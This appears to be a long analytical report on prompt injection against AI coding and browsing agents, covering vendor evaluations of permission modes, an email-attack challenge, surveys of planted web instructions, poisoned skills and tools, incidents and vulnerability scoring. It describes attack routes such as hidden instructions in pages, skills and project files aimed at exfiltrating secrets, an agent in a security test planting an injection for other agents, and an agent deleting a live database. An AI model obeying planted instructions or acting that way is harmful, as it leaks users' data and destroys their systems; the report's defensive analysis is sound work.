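GPT-5 judged the outcomes, and human reviewers disagreed with about 9% of its verdicts on attack success. An error of that size matters little when half of all attacks succeed, but it would make the test useless for distinguishing a 0.1% success rate from a 1% rate, the range where the best products now score.

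### One set of attacks, four settings

Trajectory Labs, a testing company, compared the public versions of Claude Code and Codex as of 17 July under different permission settings. It ran each of 72 scenarios 10 times and withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, which had commissioned the evaluation. An attack counted as successful if it led to an action that would cause irreversible harm outside a test, such as stealing sensitive data, financial fraud or phishing for credentials. Anthropic published the results in August 2026 alongside the decision to make auto mode the default.

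| Product and setting | Model | Success rate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% for each | 0 of 720 for each |
| Claude Code, bypass mode | Average for the latest Claude models | 0.09% | About 2 of 2,160 |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

The count for bypass mode assumes that the average covers the same three Claude models.

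None of these settings was a default at the time of the test. The default in both products was for a person to answer approval prompts, and Anthropic reported no results for that. The evaluation compares only ways of running an agent without a person, so it cannot show how much safer or riskier they are than the settings most people had.

Both products used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own browser extensions. Anthropic therefore says the results measure the underlying model more than a complete product. Using this connection may also have made the network limits in Codex's sandbox less effective, because a browser has to reach live sites to be useful. Anthropic reports that OpenAI's models did worse on tasks that involved operating a browser.

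The figures provide very little evidence about how much protection auto mode adds, because the Claude models themselves resisted almost every attack even in bypass mode, so the checking model had almost nothing left to catch. If the two modes were equally safe, two successful attacks would both fall in bypass mode about a quarter of the time by chance.

Auto-review cut successful attacks on Codex by about 69% compared with Full Access. In OpenAI's own artificial tests, it caught 99.3% of prompt injections. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the attacks and tools differed, but the gap is a reason to distrust a detection rate measured on one vendor's examples. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change the result.

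Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which is not in the table, so all four tested models faced attacks designed for a different model. It is unclear which models this favoured. Attacks often transfer between related models, which would put the newer Claude models at a disadvantage. But Anthropic had probably studied Opus 4.7's weaknesses before training its successors, whereas OpenAI had no such opportunity. Gray Swan's competition offers some evidence that attacks tuned on a resistant model are a hard test for others. The 44 attacks in its benchmark that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5.

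The comparison between vendors would have been fairer if Trajectory Labs had tuned a separate set of attacks on each product. That would probably have raised the attack success rates for both. It might also have changed the gap between them, but it's impossible to tell from the published results in which direction.

### What zero successes can show

Willison quotes an Anthropic employee's remark that the company should have titled its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Some arithmetic shows why the evaluation cannot support that. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce *n* failures in a row at least 5% of the time is

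p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is close to 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound. For 720 tries, it is about 0.42%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries would still succeed about a third of the time.

But 10 runs of the same scenario are not independent. If an attack that fails once nearly always fails again, the repeats add almost no information, and the sample is effectively 72 cases. The upper bound is then about 4.1%, ten times what it would be if every run were independent.

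The truth is probably somewhere in between. Statisticians adjust for this with an effective number of tries,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between them, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical ones. Gray Swan's competition gives a rough idea of ρ. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models that they had beaten, at least half worked again, although only a few per cent of all attempts had worked originally. That implies a correlation of about 0.5. With 10 runs per scenario, 720 tries are then worth about 131 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 2.3%. The estimate borrows a correlation from older models and different scenarios, so it is only a guide to the size of the correction.

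Combining the results from the three Claude models does not help much, because the 2,160 tries still cover the same 72 scenarios. If those scenarios lack a certain kind of attack, all three models will appear to resist it.

| Result with no successes | Tries, if independent | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary injections against one product (Szczepaniak and colleagues) | 30 | 9.5% |
| Trajectory Labs, counting scenarios | 72 | 4.1% |
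| Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser scenarios | 129 | 2.3% |
| Trajectory Labs, counting every run | 720 | 0.42% |
| Irarrázaval's email challenge | 6,000 | 0.05% |

Szczepaniak and colleagues give 11% for 30 tries because they use a two-sided interval. Every bound in the table also assumes that the tries are a fair sample of the attacks that matter. The bounds for Trajectory Labs apply to attacks like its 72, which it tuned on Opus 4.7 and wrote without being able to study how auto mode fails. They would not cover an attack designed for the tested product, such as Rehberger's successful attack on Claude Code, even if each scenario were run 1,000 times.

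### Six thousand emails

Irarrázaval's email challenge has the lowest bound in the table because so many people took part. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes the first three days, when about 1,600 people sent 4,000 emails. The assistant, Fiu, ran on OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 and had access to a file of secrets. About 15 lines of instructions told it never to reveal the file, and never to run commands or send data out because of an email. The attackers impersonated administrators, invented emergencies and wrote in several languages, but none of them got the secret.

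According to the challenge's website, hackmyclaw (2026), the assistant, Fiu, could send email and was only instructed not to do so without its owner's approval. The result is therefore good evidence that a strong model with short, specific rules can withstand many amateur attacks by email. That was not true of the models that Greshake and colleagues tested in 2023. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, takes the result as a sign that the laboratories' training against prompt injection is working.

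Several features of the challenge made attacks harder than usual. Attackers could use only email, and Fiu normally did not reply, so they had almost no information about why an attempt had failed. Irarrázaval says most attempts were single messages. He thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once. The prize eventually reached $1,000, which may have been too little to attract people with a valuable new technique.

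Fiu also worked out what was happening and, around the 500th email, wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. After a few hundred attacks it had begun skipping emails that looked like further attempts, and Irarrázaval restarted it several times. An assistant with an ordinary mailbox would see one hostile email among dozens of genuine ones and have much less reason to be suspicious.

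The upper bound of 0.05% assumes that all 6,000 emails were independent tries against the same unsuspecting assistant. If only the first 500 emails fit that assumption, the bound is 0.6%. If each of the roughly 2,000 senders counts as one try, because people tend to repeat their own ideas, it is 0.15%. Both bounds are low, but they apply only to the kind of attack people sent. Willison found the result surprising, but he still would not deploy a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

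In Zhao and colleagues' test, only one email attack succeeded against the same model. It happened while the agent was reading recent emails and replying to them, which is closer to what people want from a mail assistant than guarding a file.

Another OpenClaw assistant did much worse when attacked by email. Varonis' *OpenClaw agent leaked mock AWS keys and CRM data in phishing tests* describes an agent that received a casual message from "Dan" asking for the login details of a test system. The agent forwarded mock cloud keys, database passwords and server access to an outside Gmail address. The email was a simple request that a colleague might plausibly make. The 6,000 failed emails should reassure an OpenClaw owner only if their own assistant has a similar model, similar rules and no easier way for an attacker to get in.

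## Attacks seen in real use

Attacks outside the laboratory leave four kinds of evidence. In the running example, someone might find the planted instruction on the attacker's page, or a security product might flag it as the agent reads it. A log might show that the agent obeyed and opened the password file. The developer might discover that an intruder has used the passwords. Each kind is stronger evidence of harm than the one before, and harder to collect. Most published figures count planted text or flagged attempts, so they provide little evidence about which attacks succeed.

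### Planted text on the web

In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. The team searched for common injection phrases, used Google's Gemini model to judge whether each match seemed out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. The filtering was needed because most pages containing such phrases are articles about prompt injection.

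Much of what remained was pranks, self-promotion, guidance for AI summaries and attempts to keep AI systems away. One site sent these systems to a page that never finishes loading. A few pages tried to steal data or delete files, but Google found them crude, and the one it gave as an example of data theft was a site owner's experiment. Google saw little use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

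The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give counts, so this could be a rise from 25 pages to 33. It also doesn't say whether it adjusted for the varying size of the monthly archives. The study is therefore better evidence of what kinds of injections people plant than of how fast the practice is growing.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. More than half of the initial matches were false alarms. Searches of two services that index internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 injections, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

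Site operators themselves wrote about 81% of the injections in the web archive, and visitors' comments supplied under 2%. Many of the operators wanted to stop AI systems from copying their content or to detect automated visitors. In the full collection, 157 injections were meant to trigger a destructive command and 13 were meant to extract secrets or an AI system's private instructions, together about 1.1% of the total.

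The team tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing them, with each page presented in four formats. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). The rate was 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed commercial ones. The injections succeeded more often when a page was stripped to plain text, probably because this removed the signs that the instruction had been hidden. None of the models had tools, so the test did not measure how often an agent would have deleted a file or made a payment.

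Both studies miss pages behind logins, pages that show the planted text only to AI visitors, and planted text with unfamiliar wording. A skilled attacker would use all of these, so the counts are a lower bound and leave out the most dangerous cases.

### What security companies find

Forcepoint, which sells web filtering, published ten examples the day before Google's study. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes instructions on live sites for AI agents to, among other things, transfer $5,000 through PayPal, delete a backup folder and hand over an API key. Forcepoint found them by searching its own traffic data for a few well-known phrases. Sewani concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but gives no example of an agent that obeyed, so the evidence shows only that the instructions were on the sites.

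Some of the ten may not have been serious attacks. The one meant to obtain an API key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking exercise. Another was meant to make summaries credit the site's author and repeat the word "cows".

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes 12 similar cases and one with a clearer criminal purpose. A page advertising military glasses at a fake discount contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this kind of attack fooling an ad reviewer in actual use. Its list and Forcepoint's include the same PayPal site, so adding the two together would count that site twice.

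Check Point, another security vendor, counts attempts that its own products flag. Its report *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* says that indirect prompt injections rose fivefold in three months, but the underlying measure is detections of long malicious inputs. Check Point treats long inputs as a sign of indirect injection because web pages and documents are long. According to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), these detections rose about fivefold between March and May and approached 1% of everything the company observed, while detections of short malicious inputs stayed roughly level.

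An increase in attacks is only one possible explanation for the rise. The report notes that customers' agents were also reading more long documents, which could raise the figure even if the share of hostile documents stayed the same. False alarms also matter at such low rates. Suppose 0.2% of inputs are attacks and the detector catches them all but also flags 0.5% of harmless inputs. It would then flag about 0.7% of inputs, and most of those flags would be wrong. Check Point cites the web study and Forcepoint's ten examples, but neither measures what Check Point's customers' agents encounter.

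In Check Point's earlier data, from late 2025, attackers most often wanted a system's private instructions. But Rojas-Carulla explains in *What Early Attacks on AI Agents Tell Us About 2026* that the company's data for that period combined attacks on customers' systems with attempts in Gandalf: Agent Breaker, an online hacking game. The game's players may have different goals from people trying to steal money.

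### Tools, skills and project files

Attackers can reach coding agents by publishing components that developers install. Between July and October 2026, Ox Security, which sells software security tools, examined 542,207 open-source components from the package registries npm and PyPI and from collections of MCP servers and agent skills. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 22% of the MCP servers Ox flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, which means hostile instructions in a tool's description. Of the flagged skills, 26% contained one or the other, and 44% contained instructions for the agent to send data out.

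These percentages are shares of the flagged items, not of everything Ox examined. If Ox had flagged 1% of all MCP servers, for example, the 22% would be about one server in 450. The survey is more useful for comparing methods. None of the flagged skills ran code on installation, compared with 16% of flagged MCP servers, so a malicious skill usually depends on the agent to carry out the attack.

Counting injections in skills also requires a careful definition, because a skill is a set of instructions the agent is supposed to follow. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) counts only hidden or deceptive instructions that fall outside the skill's stated purpose, and uses language models and fixed rules to find them. A skill that openly uploads files to a backup service would not count, even though it sends data out.

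Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology repacked 1,613 real malicious skills that at least one detector had originally flagged. The repacked skills got past every scanner more than 90% of the time. A survey based on scanning may therefore mostly count careless attackers.

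A skill's instructions can also change after it passes inspection. In June 2026, AIR published a harmless fake skill that directed agents to a web address for further instructions, then changed the content at that address. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the skill's submission and review on GitHub, providing independent evidence that it passed review. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports a claim by AIR, which sells security products, that the skill reached 26,000 agents.

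Some attackers use project files instead. *The acceleration curve*, a list of campaigns by the vendor Phoenix Security, includes one from May 2026 called TrapDoor. The attackers hid instructions, written in invisible characters, in files that coding agents read when they open a project. They wanted the agent to run what looked like a security scan but sent secrets out.

Such an instruction can also come from someone the developer already relies on. In May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a testing library for Java, aimed an instruction at coding agents. Checking who published the package would not have helped, because the publisher was genuine, but a sandbox would have limited the agent no matter who wrote the text.

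### Which set-ups attackers aim at

The table sorts the 12 numbered Unit 42 cases and Forcepoint's ten by what an agent would need in order to follow the planted instructions.

| What the agent needs | Unit 42 | Forcepoint |
|---|---|---|
| Only the ability to read and write text | 5 | 5 |
| A way to make payments | 4 | 2 |
| A shell or control of a database | 2 | 1 |
| Private data or a logged-in browser | 1 | 2 |

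About half of the two companies' examples would work on an ordinary summariser or search assistant if the model obeyed, and the harm would be a biased or useless answer. The rest need more access, but both companies chose their examples to illustrate serious threats. In the web study by Khodayari and colleagues, which did not select for severity, about one injection in 90 was meant to run a command or obtain a secret.

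People who plant instructions on the open web mostly target what AI products do by default, partly because it is easier. They cannot choose which agents will visit a page, but almost any agent can produce a summary. A planted payment instruction depends on reaching an agent that can pay and does not ask its user first.

The scam advertisement is different because the attack could work without the target having a dangerous tool. An ad reviewer approves or rejects ads, and the scammer only wants it to approve one it should reject. Restricting the reviewer's network or file access would not help.

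Skills and project files give attackers much better targets, because the people who install them usually run coding agents. These agents come with a shell and can often access credentials. An attack can work on an ordinary installation as long as nobody stops the command. Attackers therefore appear to aim at ordinary products, though they are more likely to succeed against users who have loosened the settings.

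### Agents that obeyed, and losses

There is far less evidence of agents following injected instructions. Attackers probably used prompt injection to gain access in the Cline compromise, but nobody has proved it. We know about EchoLeak, which worked on a product with its default settings, because researchers found and reported it.

The closest case to documented theft on a larger scale is ClawHavoc, a campaign that put more than 300 malicious skills on one marketplace. Help Net Security reports that the skills instructed agents to install a program as a routine setup step, which then targeted browser logins, keychain passwords, server keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The article doesn't give the number of victims or the total loss. It also doesn't report how many agents ran the program unprompted and how many users approved the step. The case shows that criminals use this method, but not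 how often it succeeds.

Other well-known incidents are easy to mistake for prompt injection. Check Point Research describes a breach of Mexican government systems in which the attacker put instructions in a file that their own coding agent read at the start of each session, in order to get around its safety rules. This was a jailbreak, and it did not depend on the victims using AI.

Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) lists two more cases, based on work by the vendor Noma Security. In the first, an outsider used a malicious code proposal to put instructions to wipe files and cloud resources into Amazon Q, Amazon's coding extension. The article reports no loss. In the second, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database with more than 1,200 executive records by mistake. No attacker was involved, so including this case in a total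 for attacks would overstate the damage attackers caused.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, AI agents with open internet access targeted real people and organisations. Willison writes that one agent, running on Claude Mythos 5, hid a prompt injection aimed at other coding agents in a GitHub issue. A suspicious outsider deliberately ran the agent's malicious code in a sandbox, which gave the agent brief access to the sandbox. The institute reported that the attempts failed and that, as far as it knew, nobody was harmed.

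### Why large incidents have been few

One explanation is that these attacks are hard to carry out or not worthwhile. Google takes roughly this view of the past. It writes that attackers consider whether an attack is worthwhile, that prompt injection seemed exotic and difficult, and that hijacked systems often could not carry out harmful actions reliably.

A simple formula shows how much the return depends on configuration. If *n* agents read a page, a share *a* can perform the action without further approval, a share *p* of those obey, and each success earns *g*, then after costs *c* the expected profit is

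n × a × p × g − c.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 agents read a page asking for $5,000, that one in 1,000 can pay without approval, and that 1% of those obey. The attacker can expect one success, worth $5,000. If only one agent in 100,000 can pay without approval, and the model is just as easy to fool, the expected return falls to $50, which may not cover the cost of getting the page read.

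A quiet past may be a poor guide to the future because the terms in the formula can change. More agents with payment access would raise *a*, and attackers who use AI to write and spread their attacks would lower *c*. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication for these reasons. Better models would lower *p*, and Irarrázaval's email challenge suggests this is already happening. Whether attacks increase depends on which of these changes happens faster.

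Rehberger's less comforting explanation, in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, is that people are mistaking luck for safety. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in its booster rockets on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, although the seals had not become any safer. Similarly, someone who runs an agent in bypass mode for six months without trouble may take this as evidence that the mode is safe. Willison predicted a "challenger disaster" for coding agents in 2026, and in August he wrote that he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year.

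A record without serious attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 1,000 companies run the same set-up for a year without a serious attack, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% a year, at the 95% confidence level. Among 100,000 companies, that is about 300 serious attacks a year. The calculation also assumes that the danger stays constant, but attackers can wait until enough agents have access to something valuable and then use one working method against many of them at once.

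The two explanations are compatible. Attacks may have been unprofitable so far, and users may still be wrong to conclude that their settings are safe. They have different implications for what to do next, however. Loosening permissions gradually is reasonable if good models and checks are what keep attackers away, but the same record doesn't support it if attackers have mostly not tried. Telling these cases apart would require knowing how often capable attackers have tried and failed against agents with valuable access, which none of the figures above measures.

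### What the records leave out

Poor logs make real attacks hard to identify. Noma, as reported by Help Net Security, says a company can see an agent load a skill and later send an email or delete a file, but can only guess which instruction caused the action. The step between loading the skill and taking the action happens inside the model. The victim's employer might see nothing of an attack like ShadowLeak, which ran on OpenAI's servers.

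A victim may therefore notice the loss without recognising the cause. If someone uses the developer's stolen passwords three weeks later, an investigator will find a login with valid credentials, which looks the same whether the passwords came from a hijacked agent, a phishing email or an old leak. Even a company that identifies the cause may prefer not to publish it.

Security vendors have a commercial reason to publish large numbers of detections, and victims have good reason to keep quiet about losses. The gap between reported attempts and reported losses is therefore probably wider than the real one, which makes attacks seem more likely to fail than they are. Nobody knows how large this error is, so it would be wrong to scale up the known cases by an assumed factor.

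Missing records matter less when victims are likely to notice and report the harm. A developer whose files disappear will notice the same day, as Replit's customer presumably did, and has good reason to report it. The lack of reports that text planted on web pages has wiped people's machines is therefore fairly good evidence that such instructions rarely work. Stolen data stays where it was and its owner may never learn that it was copied, so a lack of reported thefts is much weaker evidence that instructions to steal data rarely work.

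The missing records also weaken Rehberger's comparison with Challenger, but that isn't reassuring. NASA's engineers could examine the damaged seals after each flight, so they had a record of near misses, which they misjudged. Most people who run agents have no such record. If an agent reads a hostile page and ignores the instruction in it, or follows the instruction and fails only because a web address was out of date, the user sees an ordinary summary.

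## How severity scores and bug-bounty rules treat configuration

Because records of successful attacks are sparse, companies often use severity scores to decide which flaws to fix first. Most of these scores come from CVSS, which the US non-profit FIRST maintains. In its guide to version 3.1, FIRST (2019) warns that a score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk.

Of the factors in the earlier formula for total risk, a CVSS base score reflects how easily an attack works and how much damage it does, but not how many people use the vulnerable configuration or how often they face an attack. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) explicitly places the number of affected customers outside its scope.

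### What each version assumes about settings

To produce a base score, an analyst answers a fixed set of questions, called metrics. They include whether the attack works over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, whether a user has to take part, and how much confidentiality, integrity and availability the victim loses. A formula turns the answers into a number.

Under version 3.1, if an attack needs a particular configuration, the analyst scores the flaw as if that configuration were present, provided it is reasonable. FIRST's two examples of unreasonable configurations are disabling security features and using a non-default setting that the vendor explicitly says nobody should ever use. An ordinary opt-in setting is neither, so requiring one does not lower the score.

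Version 4.0 divides an attack's preconditions between two metrics. Attack Complexity covers defences the attacker must get past, such as a secret key or the randomising of a program's memory. Attack Requirements covers conditions that arise from how the system is deployed or run and don't exist mainly for security. One example is a race condition, where an attack works only if events happen in the right order.

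An opt-in setting seems to belong under Attack Requirements, but FIRST also tells analysts to assume any configuration the attack needs and not to let it affect any base metric. These instructions conflict because Attack Requirements is itself a base metric. One of FIRST's worked examples suggests that analysts should record non-default settings as attack requirements. FIRST did so for a flaw in the web server NGINX that needed an extra module and a particular configuration. Assured's *CVSS 4.0 Released* quotes its reasoning: "Neither of those are default scenarios". An analyst who had read only the general rule could reasonably have recorded no attack requirement.

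### One flaw scored both ways

Suppose text on an attacker's page can make a coding agent open the developer's password file and send it out without an approval prompt. The attack could work on the default settings, or it could work only if the developer has switched on a documented option that lets the agent use the network freely and that the maker does not warn against.

The default case closely resembles CVE-2025-55284, a real flaw in Claude Code versions before 1.0.4. According to OSV's *GHSA-x5gv-jw7f-j6xj* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, Claude Code's list of safe commands was too broad, so an attacker who could get text in front of the agent could make it read a file and send the contents over the network without the user's confirmation. OSV lists a CVSS 4.0 score of 7.1, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) lists a CVSS 3.1 score of 7.5. The default case would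 get the same scores if the analyst made the same scoring choices.

| How the analyst treats the setting | Version 3.1 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Works on the default | 7.5 (High) | 7.1 (High) |
| Needs the opt-in, which the analyst assumes is on | 7.5 (High) | 7.1 (High) |
| Needs the opt-in, recorded as an attack requirement | No such metric | 6.0 (Medium) |

Many companies set repair deadlines by severity band, so the analyst's reading of two conflicting sentences could determine how soon someone fixes the flaw.

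The calculation behind the 6.0 is coarse. Version 4.0 sorts flaws into classes, each with a six-digit code and a top score, then deducts a little for flaws milder than the worst in their class. Red Hat (2023) and other contributors published code for the calculation, and Debian's *constants4.py* contains the table of top scores. The default case falls into class 101200, where the top score is 7.2 and the deduction is 0.14. An attack requirement changes the second digit and moves the case to class 111200, where the top score is 6.1 and the deduction is 0.11.

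That second digit can only be 0 or 1. It is 1 if the attack has to get past a defence, needs a special deployment, or both. The hypothetical flaw therefore scores 6.0 whether it needs the opt-in setting, has to evade a filter for planted instructions, or both. Each extra condition in the chain of six described earlier lowers the probability of harm, but once one of these two applies, adding the other doesn't lower the score.

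How to score the user's part in the attack is also a matter of judgement. The developer asked the agent to read the page but did nothing else to help the attacker. Version 3.1 offers only "none" and "required" for user interaction. The 7.5 is based on "none", and "required" would lower it to 6.5. Version 4.0 adds a middle value, "passive", for people who take part without realising it, which suits indirect prompt injection much better.

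### Adjusting the score for one site

An organisation that uses a product can adjust a flaw's base score with environmental metrics, which describe the organisation's defences and how much the data matters. It can also account for whether anyone is known to be exploiting the flaw. If it leaves these metrics blank, version 4.0 assumes the worst case.

The table applies such changes to the hypothetical flaw under version 4.0. The second row changes the base metrics and applies when the analyst knows what the passwords give access to.

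| What the analyst knows | Default flaw | Opt-in flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| The passwords also expose all the data on another system | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| Only a proof of concept exists | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| The data matters little to this organisation | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Nothing can leave the agent's sandbox | 0 | 0 |

The access a stolen file gives an attacker changes the score about as much as whether the attack needs an opt-in setting, and vendors can't easily know what that access is. Assured expects analysts to disagree over whether stolen credentials belong in the base score, because that depends on what a customer stored on the machine.

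An organisation that has switched on the risky option for all its developers can also raise the score, overriding the attack requirement to return the opt-in flaw from 6.0 to 7.1. The zero in the last row is correct only if data has no way out of the sandbox. An analyst might have entered zero for Claude Cowork, which could reach only listed domains, before PromptArmor got files out through one of them.

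These adjustments address much of the criticism that CVSS ignores configuration, but organisations have to make them. The US National Vulnerability Database supplies only base scores, according to its *Vulnerability Metrics*, and Assured doubts that many organisations keep their environmental scores up to date. Most people therefore see a score that isn't specific to any installation.

### Popular but discouraged settings

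Bypass mode is hard to classify as reasonable or unreasonable. According to Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in this mode. It turns off approval prompts, which makes it unreasonable by FIRST's first example. It doesn't clearly fit the second example, because using it goes against Anthropic's advice on an ordinary laptop but not in an isolated environment such as a container.

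FIRST does not explain how to score a flaw that needs an unreasonable configuration. An analyst might score the product in a reasonable configuration, where the attack fails and there is nothing to score. A quarter of sessions would then have no score.

The general rule in version 4.0 drops the proviso about reasonable configurations, so an analyst could assume bypass mode and give the flaw its full score. But an agent in bypass mode runs commands without asking because the user told it to. If every planted instruction that reached such an agent scored 7.1 or more, the scores would reflect the setting rather than a defect that anyone could patch.

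A better test might be how common the configuration is. Version 4.0 comes close to this test, since an attack has no requirements if the attacker can expect success against "all or most instances" of the flaw. Apache, which develops open-source server software, goes further in its own severity ratings and, according to Assured, does not rate a flaw as critical if the attack needs an unlikely configuration. By that standard, a discouraged setting would probably count as likely if a quarter of sessions used it, while a harmless-looking option that nobody turns on would not.

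### Attacks that work only sometimes

CVSS suits flaws that work every time, or every time once the attacker has met some condition. But whether a prompt injection works depends on what the model happens to output. If a page with planted instructions succeeds in 2% of attempts, the analyst has to express that rate with metrics that each allow only two values.

Attack Complexity is a poor fit for an injection that works only some of the time, because FIRST excludes the number of attempts from that metric. Attack Requirements fits better, since it covers attacks that may succeed only occasionally and that an attacker may have to launch repeatedly. An analyst could also argue that a model's training to resist injection is a defence the attacker has to evade, which would make Attack Complexity high. For the hypothetical flaw, either argument gives a score of 6.0.

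An attack that works 2% of the time and one that works 40% of the time would both score 6.0. With 100 independent attempts, even the weaker attack has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, but an attacker who gets only one attempt will usually fail with either. The score doesn't show whether a user faces one attempt or many. Similarly, Microsoft's 9.3 for EchoLeak doesn't show how often Copilot would have retrieved the attacker's email.

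A useful report of such a flaw would give the severity score, the number of attempts and successes, and the model and version, since a new model can change the success rate even if the surrounding software stays the same.

### How much analysts disagree

Analysts can also reach very different scores for the same flaw under the same CVSS version, as the Claude Code case shows. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-55284 @anthropic-ai/claude-code* uses version 3.1 and rates the flaw as causing a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, with effects beyond the vulnerable program. Those ratings give a base score of 10.0, while OpenCVE lists 7.5. The lower score fits the published description better, because the flaw let an attacker read and send files.

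Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues measured this kind of disagreement in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024) by asking 196 people who use CVSS professionally to score common types of flaw under version 3.1. Participants were inconsistent on the attack's route, whether a user had to take part, and whether the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component. Nine months later, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% of those 59 gave a different severity rating than before.

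The metrics explained more of the errors than the participants' experience or knowledge of the documentation did, although 30% had never read it. Most participants (85%) considered CVSS inconsistent, but 80% found it useful.

The study did not include prompt injection, and version 4.0 has since replaced one of the troublesome metrics and refined another. But disagreement over configuration may well be worse than these results suggest, because Wunder and colleagues concentrated on metrics that depend less on context. They did this because experts in a preliminary survey had trouble with several other metrics, where the answers depended on context such as how people typically install the software. With AI agents, the main dispute is often over what the typical installation is.

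### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has proposed a score that takes an agent's powers into account. It is called AIVSS, and Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates its version 0.8 to 19 March. In its own document, OWASP starts from a CVSS version 4.0 base score, *B*, and adds an uplift for the agent:

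uplift = (10 − B) × (F / 10) × T

AIVSS = (B + uplift) × M

*F* is the sum of ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The factors are autonomy, tools, natural-language control, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changing identity, work with other agents, and the ability to modify itself. *T* is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a proof of concept exists, and 0.50 if neither is known. *M* is 1.00 with weak or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation, and 0.67 with strong mitigation.

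For a flaw with a base score of 7.0, a factor sum of 6 and a proof of concept, the uplift is 3 × 0.6 × 0.97, or about 1.75. The final score is 8.7 with weak mitigation, 7.3 with partial mitigation and 5.9 with strong mitigation.

OWASP's scoring takes configuration into account directly, so a minor technical flaw can score high because of the agent around it. For such a flaw, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because patching the flaw alone would leave most of the risk in place. A CVSS base score doesn't provide this kind of guidance.

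However, the settings that matter most barely change the score. For example, the hypothetical flaw at 7.1, with a proof of concept, no mitigation and a total of 5 for the nine factors other than autonomy, scores 8.5 if a person approves every action, which sets autonomy to 0. It scores 8.8 if the agent acts on live systems with no approval, which sets autonomy to 1. Both scores are in the High band, and OWASP tells assessors to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so turning off every approval prompt would make no practical difference to the rating.

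The assessor could also count the approval prompts as partial mitigation, which would lower the score from 8.5 to 7.1, but the zero for autonomy already gives credit for those prompts. That zero is generous because it treats human approval as a full check, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

Strong limits lower the score too little. The lowest value of *M* is 0.67, so even a tested sandbox that lets nothing out can cut the score by only a third, from 8.8 to 5.9. The environmental metrics in CVSS can reduce the same flaw's score to zero. OWASP defends the minimum by arguing that no mitigation fully removes the risk from an unpredictable agent. That is true of an agent in general but less convincing for a specific theft that a closed network makes impossible. OWASP describes the value as provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations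 report their experience.

Keeping the score current may be the harder problem. Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, counted 555 stable releases of Codex between January and mid-July. If 3% of them changed the agent enough to require a new assessment, a company would have had to rescore the same flaw more than 15 times. Westcott works for Spektion, which sells software that monitors agents as they run, so he has a commercial reason to prefer monitoring to scoring. His arithmetic is still a good reason to be cautious about any score that depends on the current settings of a fast-changing product.

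### Scores that assume the worst

Some risk scores rest on the assumption that the attacker succeeds. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 57 MCP threats and rates them with DREAD, which adds up ratings for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, the number of affected users and how easily an attacker can discover the weakness. Tool poisoning scored 46.5 out of 50.

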